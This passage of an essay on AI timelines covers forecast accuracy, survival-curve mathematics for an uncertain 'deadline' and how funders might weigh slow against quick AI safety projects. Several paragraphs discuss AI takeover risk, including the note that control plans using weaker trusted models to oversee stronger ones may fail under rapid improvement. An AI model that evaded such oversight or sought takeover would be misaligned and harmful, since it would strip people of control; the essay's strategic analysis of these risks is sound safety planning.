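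This is a good reason to distrust the polls, but it does not fully explain METR's result. Multiplying 1.24 by 1.12 gives about 1.4, which matches METR's figure for all developers but is well below its 1.9 for Anthropic. OpenAI's researchers may also gain less from AI than Anthropic's do, and their answers exclude any gains they already had from GPT-5.2. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

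His last piece of evidence is that Google DeepMind has caught up in public models, although many people thought its internal models were weaker. If better internal models were now the main source of progress, the leaders should have pulled further ahead. They may still do so, since nobody outside the companies can compare their unreleased models.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends partly on what caused the acceleration so far. If AI caused it, better models should speed up the work on their successors, and progress may keep accelerating. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence within a year. If a one-time increase in experimental compute caused it, progress could stay fast for a while without accelerating further.

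Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a position between Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He agrees with the direction of the recent updates but thinks people should have made many of them months earlier, and that some are now overreacting. He considers a plan bad if it needs more time than 2027 or has no fallback if the crucial events come later. That seems right for a research portfolio, and it does not require settling the dispute over METR's figures.

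### How past forecasts scored

Nobody can score most of these forecasts directly yet, because the events have not happened, but many of the same people also made shorter-term predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of real events with the pace in their scenario. They estimated a pace for each quantitative prediction, where 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast, and then averaged across categories. The average was about 0.65, so a year of progress in the scenario took about eighteen months.

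The average combines very different results. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would reach 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The choice of average also matters, because weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75%. In July 2026, with more data, the authors revised their overall figure from 65% to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70–90%.

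The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% figure mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction. The speedup that AI gave to research, which matters most for the scenario, was only 17% of what the authors had predicted. One of them replied that revenue had since overtaken the prediction. METR's November study bears more directly on the objection, because Lifland and colleagues estimate from it that the speedup from AI is five months ahead of the scenario.

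*AI 2027* was still one of the more accurate forecasts of the period, because most others predicted slower progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

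Todd includes his own misses, such as his August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have a combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion in July. The largest error was in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

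In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that within two months she thought her January forecast was much too low. She had guessed that by the end of the year the best model would complete 24-hour software tasks half the time. In January, the best model could do this for tasks of about five hours. Two months later the estimate was about 12 hours, though it was very uncertain.

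These scores are good evidence that people recently underestimated AI, but they come from one period of unusually fast progress and mostly concern benchmarks and revenue. Todd notes that forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and economic growth so far. Someone could underestimate the pace of progress on FrontierMath and still be right that replacing human researchers will take a long time.

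### Movement in both directions

The earliest AI forecasts were too optimistic. Between 2020 and 2024, the expected date for advanced AI moved decades earlier. Some of the most careful forecasters then moved it several years later in 2025, and it moved earlier again in 2026. A planner relying only on the 2025 changes would have expected further delays just before the sharpest shortening in the AI Futures Project's published updates. Plans should allow for the date moving later, but past forecasts do not establish a pattern of delay.

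The deadline could also move later because people decide to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's August dates assume that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, and its November dates assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The team wants an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. More than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for an international effort to build the tools needed to manage the pace of development. If governments or companies slow development, 2027 could pass without a Superhuman AI Researcher even though the forecasters had judged the technology correctly. Planners should record the assumption about slowdowns next to each date. Otherwise they may mistake a successful pause for proof that short timelines are always wrong, and be unprepared when the pause ends.

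## Turning a moving forecast into a probability for each year

Suppose a forecaster tells a funder in December 2026 that the deadline is about five years away, meaning that it is as likely to come sooner as later. That leaves a 50% chance that the deadline comes after 2031, and part of that 50% lies after 2036, when a ten-year project would finish. If the funder plans as though the deadline were certain to come in 2031, every ten-year project looks hopeless. To find out how likely the deadline is to come after 2036, the funder needs a survival curve, which gives the chance, for each future date, that the deadline has not yet arrived.

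### Hazard and survival

Write T for the number of years until the deadline. The survival probability at t years is the chance that the wait is longer than t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t)

The hazard rate is the chance per year that the deadline arrives, given that it has not arrived yet. If f(t) is the probability density of the deadline at time t, the hazard rate is

h(t) = f(t) / S(t)

and survival depends on all the hazard up to that time:

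S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

A planner who works in whole years can multiply the yearly chances of no arrival instead of computing the integral. If the chance of arrival is 10% in the first year and 20% in the second, given no arrival in the first, the chance of no arrival in either year is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The probability of arrival in each year is the drop in that chance during the year, which is 10% for the first (from 100% to 90%) and 18% for the second (from 90% to 72%).

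The simplest curve has a constant hazard rate h, which gives S(t) = e^(−ht). Survival halves every ln 2 / h years, so a median of five years means a hazard rate of ln 2 / 5, or 13.9% a year. The chance of arrival in the first year is slightly lower, at 12.9%, because survival falls during the year. Survival is 87% at one year, 57% at four and 25% at ten, so the ten-year project that the funder dismissed has a one-in-four chance of finishing in time.

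A deadline of this kind is memoryless: the expected wait stays the same however long one has already waited. Radioactive decay works this way. An atom of cobalt-60 has a half-life of about 5.3 years, so it is as likely as not to decay within that time. If it has not decayed by 2036, the right forecast will again be 5.3 years. About 270 of a thousand such atoms will last ten years, and a physicist who has said "about five years away" of each of them every year will have made no mistake, so a forecast that stays a constant distance away is not necessarily wrong.

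### When nobody knows the hazard rate

A planner has to be unsure about the hazard rate as well as the date, because nobody has seen an AI deadline arrive. Physicists, by contrast, know the half-life of cobalt-60 because they have observed huge numbers of atoms decay.

In 1998 Peter Sozou worked out what this uncertainty does to survival. He was studying why people and animals value delayed rewards as they do, but the mathematics is the same. As Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains, Sozou assumed a constant but unknown hazard rate, with low rates more likely than high ones: p(h) = (1/k) e^(−h/k), where k is the average rate. Averaging the curves e^(−ht) over all these possible rates gives

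S(t) = 1 / (1 + kt)

With k = 0.2, the median is again five years. After five uneventful years, the median wait is ten more years, and the chance of waiting at least ten more years has risen from 33% to 50%. Each uneventful year is evidence for a low hazard rate, because with a high rate the deadline would probably have come already. Over those five years, the planner's average estimate of the rate falls from 20% to 10% a year. Each uneventful year also adds a year to the median wait, so the predicted date moves two years later.

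Ord (2023) points out in *The Lindy Effect* that the change is in what the observer knows. The deadline need not have become less likely to arrive in a given year. He starts from a different assumption, that every hazard rate between zero and some maximum K is equally likely, and obtains S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt). The table compares the three curves, with K set at about 0.32 so that they all start with a median of five years.

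| Hazard rate | Chance of 10 years, at the start | Median wait after 5 quiet years | Chance of 10 more years by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and known | 25% | 5 years | 25% |
| Constant, equally likely from 0 to K | 30% | 7.3 years | 41% |
| Constant, low rates likelier (Sozou) | 33% | 10 years | 50% |

The three curves are close at the start and far apart after five quiet years, so the assumption about the hazard rate matters most at later reviews.

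Ord also describes an extreme case, the Pareto distribution with exponent 1. For something that has already lasted t₀ years, the chance that it lasts at least t years in total is t₀/t. This is one half when t = 2t₀, so the median remaining wait always equals the time already waited. Turchi's fusion reactor, always as many years away as the research was old, fits this curve. Sozou's function 1/(1 + 0.2t), where t counts years from now, also fits because it equals 5/(5 + t), the Pareto curve for someone who has already waited five years.

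The astrophysicist Richard Gott derived the same distribution by assuming almost no knowledge of how long a thing will last. When his argument is applied to AI, the result depends on the start date. The median wait is about 70 years if the count starts with the first AI research in the 1950s, and four years if it starts with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. As Ord warns, the argument holds only for someone who knows nothing except the time elapsed, and anyone who follows AI knows much more than that.

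In particular, they know that AI systems are improving, which is a reason for the hazard rate to rise. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord divides Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast for AI that matches top experts by US presidential term: 28% for the rest of the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. If the first term passes without such AI, the chance for the second is 35 out of the remaining 72, or 49%. If that passes too, the chance for the third is 13 out of 37, or 35%. The hazard rate therefore rises for some years and then falls, probably because a long wait would suggest that the recent trend had stopped or had been a poor guide.

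Quiet years can lengthen the expected wait even when the hazard rate is rising. Ord shows that this happens in the long run if the rate grows as a power of time, such as in proportion to time or its square, and nobody knows the scale. The effect disappears if the rate grows exponentially, as the death rate does in old age. A planner who thinks AI is approaching a known threshold along a steady trend should expect quiet years to bring the deadline closer.

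### What a slipping date proves

A planner's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold tomorrow, weighted by how likely each is. If a planner puts the chance of ten more years at 40% but expects to put it at about 60% at the next review, whatever happens in between, they should raise it to about 60% now.

*Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains why a good forecast can drift steadily in one direction. In the earlier example of a memoryless deadline, the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 is 50%. After a quiet year, the chance for the remaining four years is 42.6%. The forecaster can predict this reduction with 87.1% confidence. In the other 12.9% of cases, the deadline arrives and the probability jumps to 100%, so the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 50%.

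Drift can also happen without a closing window. In Lewis's example, a forecaster in January 2022 gives Emmanuel Macron a 60% chance of re-election as president of France. Good news for Macron would raise the forecast to 63%, and bad news would cut it to 54%. Good news is more likely because Macron is the favorite, and if it is twice as likely as bad news, the average forecast stays at 60%. The forecaster will probably revise upward by a small amount but could revise downward by a larger one.

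The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives equal chances to deadlines two, five and eight years away, an average of five. If three years pass and the deadline has not arrived, only the last two possibilities remain, and their average is six and a half years from the original forecast. The forecast has moved a year and a half later, though the forecaster made no mistake. The forecast was too late in the histories where the deadline came in year two, but those histories are excluded when we consider only the ones where it has not yet arrived. Among the remaining histories, the predicted date is expected to move later even for a perfect forecaster.

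New evidence can still outweigh this effect and bring a forecast forward, as it did in 2026. Because the passage of time alone cannot move a forecast earlier, forecasters who brought forward their dates for advanced AI had either learned something or changed their minds about what they already knew.

Years without arrival count against a forecaster who thought them unlikely, though often less than people suppose. Compare two forecasts that each assume a constant yearly chance of arrival, one with a median of five years and the other with a median of twenty. The chance of ten years without arrival is 25% under the first and 71% under the second, so ten such years shift the odds toward the second by a factor of 2.8. A planner who began by trusting the first forecaster three times as much as the second should now trust them about equally. Those ten years would be much stronger evidence against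 someone who had been 95% sure of arrival within that time.

The averaging rule also limits how much anyone can expect their forecast to change. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that some people who now see a small risk from AI can reasonably expect to become more worried before they learn that they are safe, but only by a limited amount. A planner who gives a 25% chance of reaching 2036 before the deadline can expect at most a one-in-three chance of ever raising this to 75% or more. If the chance were higher, the average of the later probabilities would exceed 25%.

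### Fair tests of a forecaster

Since slippage proves so little, a planner needs other ways to find out whether a forecaster is biased. One is to check calibration, meaning whether events the forecaster calls 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The deadline can arrive only once, so the planner has to check the same person's forecasts of smaller events. Suppose someone forecast ten milestones five years ago, each with a median of five years. About five should have happened by now. If the forecasts were sound and the milestones independent, the chance that two or fewer had happened would be only 5.5%. The planner must include milestones still outstanding, since leaving them out would hide the worst delays. AI milestones also tend to come early or late together, so eight misses may reflect a single mistake.

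Moving before everyone else is a poor sign of forecasting skill. Lewis imagines ten questions on which the consensus is correctly 90%, and a forecaster who says 99% on all of them. Nine of the events happen, and each time the consensus moves toward the bold forecaster. But the bold forecaster has a worse Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities, at 0.196 against 0.180 (lower is better), because the one miss adds more error than the nine successes remove.

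A forecast can also be well calibrated and nearly useless. Ord shows that if someone guessed every year that each living person had as many years left as they had already lived, half of the guesses would be too high and half too low. But the guess would be ten more years for a ten-year-old and eighty more for an eighty-year-old. Planners should prefer forecasters whose ranges are both narrow and well calibrated.

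Another test measures how much a forecaster's probabilities move. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, square each change in a forecaster's probability and add up the squares until the question resolves. For a rational forecaster who starts at probability p, the total should average p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a question that starts at 50%.

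With a memoryless deadline, if five years pass without its arrival, the chance of arrival by the end of 2031 goes from 50% to 43%, 34%, 24%, 13% and finally 0%, and the squared changes add up to 0.05. If the deadline arrives in the first year, the total is 0.25, and if it arrives in the fifth, the total is 0.79. The average over all cases, weighted by probability, is exactly 0.25. A steady fall toward zero is therefore compatible with rational forecasting, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that one cannot show from a single question that a forecaster moves too little.

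Moving too much is easier to detect. On a question that starts at 50%, a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance that their squared changes will total more than about 2.07. Someone who kept switching between 30% and 70% would pass that after thirteen switches. Small changes add much less to the total. According to *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*, moving from 50% to certainty in steps of one percentage point takes about 2,500 steps on average, or four to five a week for ten years. If a forecaster's dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026, that reversal alone does not show irrationality.

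Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% too much movement. The volunteers were paid for taking part rather than for accuracy, which may have made them less careful. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, found the opposite fault in forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices. An upward revision should not help predict the direction of the next one, but in 50 of his 51 tests successive revisions tended to go the same way, as if the forecasters had been slow to accept the news. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus and found that a forecast that rose one day tended to fall the next, apparently because of random noise. There is no general correction for forecasters who move too slowly or too fast, so a planner has to check the particular forecaster.

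The movement test requires probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values could be likely for a rational person, because a small chance of a very distant outcome can move the expected value a long way. A list of median dates also omits how wide the forecast is. Planners should therefore ask for the chance of arrival by several fixed dates and keep the answers.

### From several forecasts to one curve

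The planner first draws a survival curve for each forecaster, preferably from the forecaster's own probabilities for dates such as the end of 2027, 2029, 2031, 2036 and 2046. If a forecaster gives only a median, a memoryless curve is an adequate first approximation. If the forecast is for a milestone rather than the deadline itself, the planner also has to shift the curve earlier or later by the expected gap between the two.

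The planner then adjusts the curve for the forecaster's record. If events that the forecaster expected in two years usually took three, the planner stretches the curve by a factor of 1.5, so that the new survival probability at t years is the old one at t/1.5. If the forecaster usually expects progress too late, the factor is below 1. If only a few of the forecaster's predictions have been scored, the factor should stay close to 1, especially if those predictions concerned benchmarks rather than the automation of research. The planner should also check whether the forecaster has already corrected for past errors, to avoid correcting twice.

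The planner then averages the survival probabilities from several forecasts at each date. Averaging the predicted dates instead would understate the early risk. For example, three memoryless forecasts with medians of 3, 8 and 20 years after correction have an average median of 10.3 years. A single memoryless forecast with that median would give a 13% chance of arrival within two years, but the average of the three probabilities is 20%. In *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought, Ord suggests that it would be reasonable to mix the forecasts of three experts who disagree in this way: Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil. Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

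Finally, the planner reserves some probability for much later dates, in case all the forecasters are wrong in the same direction or governments slow AI development for decades. Ord's forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. The last column of the table gives 10% of the weight to a hazard rate of 1% a year and the other 90% to the average of the three forecasters. The numbers illustrate the method and are not a forecast.

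| Years from now | Median 3 years | Median 8 years | Median 20 years | Average | With the tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 92% | 97% | 89% | 90% |
| 2 | 63% | 84% | 93% | 80% | 82% |
| 5 | 31% | 65% | 84% | 60% | 64% |
| 10 | 10% | 42% | 71% | 41% | 46% |
| 20 | 1% | 18% | 50% | 23% | 29% |

Quiet years automatically shift weight in this mixture from early forecasts to later ones. After ten quiet years, the weight on the forecaster with a median of three years would fall from 30% to about 6%, while the weight on the tail would grow from 10% to about 20%. A possibility that starts with no weight can never gain any, so even a planner who is confident of an early deadline should keep a small tail.

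The average wait is a bad summary of such a curve because it depends heavily on the tail's hazard rate, which is a guess that nobody can check. Here the median wait is about eight and a half years but the average is 23, and the tail contributes ten of those 23 years. Halving the tail's hazard rate to 0.5% would raise the average to 33 years but leave the chance of reaching year ten at 46%.

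## Valuing a project by when it pays off

To value a project, a planner needs more than a survival curve. The planner also has to estimate how much the project's results would help if they arrived in time, which may depend on when the deadline falls. The rule is to add up, over every possible deadline year T,

V = Σ P(T) × L(T) × D(T)

P(T) is the probability that the deadline falls in year T. L(T) is leverage, meaning how much a given effort improves the outcome if the deadline falls in year T. D(T) is how much useful work the project has delivered by year T. If a ten-year project has no intermediate results and nobody can use the unfinished work, D(T) is zero for every deadline before year ten.

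### How much better a slow project has to be

Under the memoryless deadline with a median of five years, a one-year project has an 87% chance of finishing in time and a ten-year project has a 25% chance. If leverage is the same at every date, the ten-year project has to be about 3.5 times as good per researcher-year to break even.

Now suppose that leverage halves if the deadline falls after ten years, perhaps because many more people will be working on the problem by then. The ten-year project can help only in those cases, so it keeps 12.5% of its value instead of 25%. The one-year project gets full credit for the 62% chance that the deadline falls between years one and ten, and half credit for the 25% chance that it falls later, so it keeps about 75% of its value. The break-even multiple is now about 6.

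The table repeats this for other forecasts. The mixed forecast is the earlier average of three forecasters, with a tail for much later dates.

| Deadline forecast | Leverage halves after year 10 | Equal leverage | Leverage 50% higher after year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless, median 3 years | 15 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Memoryless, median 5 years | 6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| Mixed | 2.9 | 2 | 1.6 |
| Memoryless, median 20 years | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

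The multiple stays above 1 no matter how much leverage late deadlines have, because a result that arrives in year one is still available in year eleven. So even if late deadlines matter most, a slow project is justified only if it achieves something that quick projects can't.

But quick results, such as tests of current models, do not always last. If the one-year result loses half its usefulness every five years, its value falls from 87% to 44%. The ten-year project then has to be only 1.7 times as good to match it, provided the ten-year result doesn't go out of date.

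The 3.5 multiple also assumes that the funder could spend the whole ten-year budget on one-year projects immediately. A single researcher would have to do ten one-year projects in a row and may not finish the later ones in time either. On average, each has about a 50% chance of being finished in time, so for them the ten-year project breaks even if it is twice as good per year of work.

Delays raise the multiple. If the ten-year project takes twenty years, its chance of finishing in time falls to 6%, and it would have to be 14 times as good as the one-year project. Intermediate results lower the multiple, so a ten-year project that delivers a fifth of its value in year three would have to be only 2.6 times as good.

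### Ord's case for slow work

Ord's *Broad Timelines*, which Forethought published in March 2026, defends slow projects using a much wider forecast. His median for transformative AI is 2038, but his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years. Such AI would double the rate of progress and, if misaligned, could take over the world. In an interview recorded in July (Wiblin 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*), he called its arrival the deadline for alignment. A planner who accepts his forecast can therefore use it without first guessing the gap between a milestone and the deadline.

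Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five. A book that needs five years to have an effect therefore keeps 80% of the value it would have with no deadline. With the five-year memoryless deadline, the same book would keep only half its value. Ord used to think there was no time to write another book after *The Precipice*, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

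Some slow projects can make up for such losses because they compound. Ord's list includes founding fields, training students, starting organizations, building movements, completing a PhD and rising through a government or large institution. His main example is Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to give much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people have joined, and Ord estimates that together they have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone.

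This example was chosen after it succeeded. Essays about long-term projects rarely mention founders whose organizations collapsed in the third year, but a funder has to include them in the average. If one attempt in ten achieves fifty times as much as the quick alternative and the other nine achieve nothing, slow projects of that kind are worth five times as much as quick ones on average, before any discount for the deadline. A factor of five would still be enough in most rows of the table, but it is far below a factor of thousands.

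Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they allow for the deadline. People's best option is often several times better than their second best, so a loss of 20% or 40% may not change which is best. In the July interview with Wiblin, he allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as 50%, but said this hardly matters if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. The arithmetic is right, so the dispute is about how often slow projects have that kind of advantage. A funder should ask applicants what would give their project that advantage.

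Ord concludes from this that people working on transformative AI probably underrate projects that need five years or more. But he adds that few people work on AI safety now compared with the number who will later, which raises the value of direct work today, sometimes by more than the deadline lowers the value of slow work. He also thinks a portfolio should lean somewhat further toward early deadlines than their probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared if transformative AI arrived early.

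Ord compares this to a town near a volcano that might erupt within one year or not for ten. He told Wiblin that one year is too short to build earthworks that divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the town only plans evacuations and the eruption takes ten years, it will have wasted the time. Different people can do the two jobs, and Ord does not think each person has to hedge against every date.

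Ord's conclusion depends heavily on his forecast. He puts more than half of his probability beyond year ten, so a ten-year project can be worth as much as a one-year project without being twice as good. If his median were three years, it would have to be eight times as good. Ord gave his forecast before METR's study of Anthropic, which led other forecasters to shorten theirs.

### Whether effort counts for more if the deadline is early

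The other disputed term in the formula is leverage. Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which they can affect most. In a Forethought note that tries to correct this, MacAskill and Mia Taylor define leverage as the expected impact of a strategy given a particular timeline. That definition includes whether the strategy pays off in time, which D(T) already covers in the formula above, so a planner who borrows their arguments has to avoid counting delay twice.

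One argument for focusing on early deadlines is that fewer people will have had time to help, so extra work makes more difference. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, derives this from ignorance about how hard the problem is. If the work needed could be anywhere from ten to ten thousand researcher-years, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of success. An extra unit of work therefore adds a chance proportional to 1/x, where x is the total work done by the deadline.

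For example, suppose a new field grows by 20% a year. By the end of year ten it will have done about 12 times as much work as by the end of year two. An extra researcher-year now would therefore add about 12 times as much to the chance of success with a two-year deadline as with a ten-year one.

This assumes that work done today does not attract more work later. Cotton-Barratt considers the opposite extreme, in which the field grows exponentially and adding 1% to the work done so far adds 1% to the total at every later date. The extra work then has the same benefit whether the deadline comes early or late.

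He filled in both models with estimates from a handful of colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, comparing AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. Their median estimates were that the early case was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that people could aim their work at it 1.5 times as well, and that the later case would receive ten times as much work in total. In the first model, this makes work on the early case about three times as valuable (0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3). The growth model depends on how much work has already been done, which the colleagues put at three times as much for the later case. That gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later case is about 50% more valuable.

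Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two models. Individual estimates of the tenfold ratio ranged from 1.4 to 30, and the lowest would reverse the first result. The probabilities are also out of date, since many forecasters now think arrival before 2035 is much more likely than his colleagues did. Still, neither case beat the other by a factor of hundreds, so an unusually good project for one can easily be better than an ordinary project for the other.

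A second argument for prioritizing early deadlines is that takeover may be more likely if the deadline is early. MacAskill and Taylor think so because, if AI research becomes fully automated soon, progress afterwards would probably be faster. Many plans for preventing takeover use weaker, trusted models to watch and train stronger ones, which works less well if the stronger ones improve very quickly. But more danger does not always mean that effort achieves more. If the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases, extra effort raises that chance most when it is near 50%. If takeover is 5% likely with a late deadline and 20% likely with an early one, extra effort should achieve about three times as much in the early case. If those chances are instead 50% and 95%, it should achieve about five times as much in the late case.

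People also understand today's systems better than those of 2040. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord called this problem nearsightedness. He thought it plausible that specific research done decades too early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, because the researcher may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach to it. An early deadline also makes it more likely that the leading developers will use safety research, because many safety researchers work at or with the companies now in the lead. By 2040, a government or companies in China might be in the lead instead.

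MacAskill and Taylor suggest that the risk could be higher if the deadline is late than if it is early. Present models learn a detailed understanding of human values from human text, which may make them unusually easy to align. A late deadline could mean AI of a different and more dangerous kind.

A late deadline, however, gives resources time to grow. MacAskill and Taylor put the past growth of the effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, at 10–25% a year. Over eight years, that would multiply its resources by between two and six. It would also make each extra dollar less useful, by Cotton-Barratt's 1/x rule. The two effects cancel for a funder whose money grows as fast as the whole field's. Growth therefore favors late deadlines only for funders who can expand faster than everyone else, or who can't find good uses for their money now. It also doesn't imply that funders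 should save most of what they have. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modeled when to spend and tentatively concluded that funders together should spend at least 5% of their capital each year, and in some cases up to 35%. Funders were spending at most 3% at the time.

If AI research is automated in 2035 or 2045 instead of 2027, scientists and philosophers will also have 8 to 18 more years to improve their understanding of the problem, probably with AI's help. The extra time helps most with questions that researchers have only begun to ask. It doesn't necessarily make an hour of work today more valuable, since later researchers may repeat that work faster and better.

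### What success would be worth at different dates

MacAskill and Taylor consider how good the future would be without an AI takeover, which most earlier arguments left out. The benefit of averting a takeover is the reduction in risk multiplied by this value, which may also depend on the date. Averting a takeover achieves less if a small group seizes power with AI's help or a war destroys much of civilization.

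Taylor and MacAskill each estimated four probabilities for each of three dates at which AI research might become fully automated. Each probability assumes that there is no AI takeover and that the problems in the rows above it do not occur. Taylor's estimate comes first in each cell and MacAskill's second. The last row is the product of the four probabilities.

| Chance of | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
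| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people in power with good values | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures to reflect or cooperate | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| All four | 21% / 4.4% | 27% / 6.8% | 16% / 4.2% |

Averting takeover is worth 29% more if automation comes in 2035 than in 2027 by Taylor's figures, and 54% more by MacAskill's. They summarize this as 30–50%. Their note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 14%, but the four figures multiply to 16%. The estimates for 2027 are lower mainly because sudden progress could let a few people take control, and those for 2045 mainly because authoritarian governments, especially China's, might have more influence by then.

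Someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore need to reduce it by about 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately could do this, so they advise these people to concentrate on early deadlines and funders to concentrate on dates nearer 2035. If automation comes in 2027, skilled people will be in short supply, and nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars before then. With more time, funders can build organizations and train staff, and later they may be able to pay for large numbers of AI researchers that people can still control. This advice is based only on leverage, so a planner still has to multiply the leverage at each date by the probability of that date.

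MacAskill and Taylor do not trust their numbers much. They call the note rough and several of its inputs "illegible guesses". They had expected the future to look better the later automation came, but changed their minds while doing the exercise. With a slightly different model, or on another day, they could have ranked 2027 first. They think the main lesson is that the calculation should include the value of success. That seems right, but a difference of 30–50% is too small and too uncertain to decide between projects. Their own estimates for 2027 of how likely a very good future is differ by a factor of four or five.

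The estimates also offer little support for ten-year projects. A ten-year project that begins in December 2026 can help only if the deadline comes after 2036, and both people who made the estimates think success would be worth less by 2045 than in 2035. If they are right, the extra value goes mostly to projects that take five to eight years. Anyone who cares only about the probability of takeover, and not about what happens if people avoid it, has no reason to make this adjustment.

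### Leaving the late work for later

Even if late deadlines are likely and have high leverage, a planner may not need to do anything about them yet. Only the people working now can help if the deadline is early, while a larger and better-informed field can do the long-term work in the 2030s if it is late. So it seems best to spend everything on early deadlines today and change course if they pass. Work on early deadlines would still keep some of its value then, because it builds a research community that can move on to other problems, as MacAskill and Taylor note.

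The most serious argument against long-horizon work is that a later field may do the same work anyway, which matters even to someone with very long timelines. The more likely this is, the less a project is worth now. Ord considers a topic with a 50% chance that others will later do a hundred times as much work on it, and a 50% chance that they will do almost nothing. Work on it now loses about half its value. If the chance of redundancy is 90%, it loses nine-tenths. Ord was discussing research by future AI systems, but the same calculation applies to a larger human field.

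A 50% chance that others will do the work if the deadline falls after year ten has the same effect in the table of break-even multiples as halving leverage in those cases. With the five-year memoryless deadline, the multiple is then 6. At a 90% chance it would be about 26, which few projects could reach. Ord thinks it is hard to be more than 90% sure that the later work will happen, because the people who could do it may not have access to the best AI tools, or may need the answer sooner than they expected.

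Some work also can't wait for a larger field, however much money that field has. Ord gives the example of a skyscraper, whose builders have to finish the structure of one story before they can start the next. Research can be serial in the same way, with each stage depending on the result of the one before. But Ord was least certain of this consideration. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most, so they don't show that any theory of alignment needs ten. An applicant who makes this argument should be able to name the stages and explain why more staff could not shorten them.

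The case is stronger for work that creates the larger field. Suppose twenty people work on a neglected problem and their number grows by 20% a year. After ten years there are 124. If the growth starts three years late, there are only 72. A planner who leaves long-term work to a future field is relying on somebody to recruit and train its members, which is slow and has to start early. Money can make up part of the difference by attracting researchers from neighboring subjects, but it can't provide supervisors who already have ten years of experience with the problem.

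## Whether AI systems can finish long projects that people start

Most of the calculations so far gave a ten-year project no credit unless people finished it before the deadline, which may be too strict. If AI systems become good at research in year three, they might do the remaining seven years of work in a few months, and the project could then meet a deadline that people working alone would miss. Passing unfinished research to AI systems that can continue it is called a handoff.

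### The case for leaving unfinished work

In *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov (2025) argues in four steps that slow research is worth doing even if the deadline is close, because people may be able to hand it off to AI systems.

1. Before the deadline, AI systems will become able to do alignment research, first with people's help and perhaps later alone.
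2. Someone has to point them at a line of research, and people can do this well only for lines that they already partly understand.
3. Where no such line exists, people have to rely more completely on the AI's own judgment about what to study.
4. So partial progress on an agenda has value now, even if people could never have finished it in time.

Ord's defense of slow work depends on a good chance that the deadline is far away, but Nesov's does not. Nesov thinks his defense applies most to agent foundations and decision theory, which people might need decades to make practical. Monitoring and interpretability are more likely to be useful soon, so they depend less on a handoff to AI systems.

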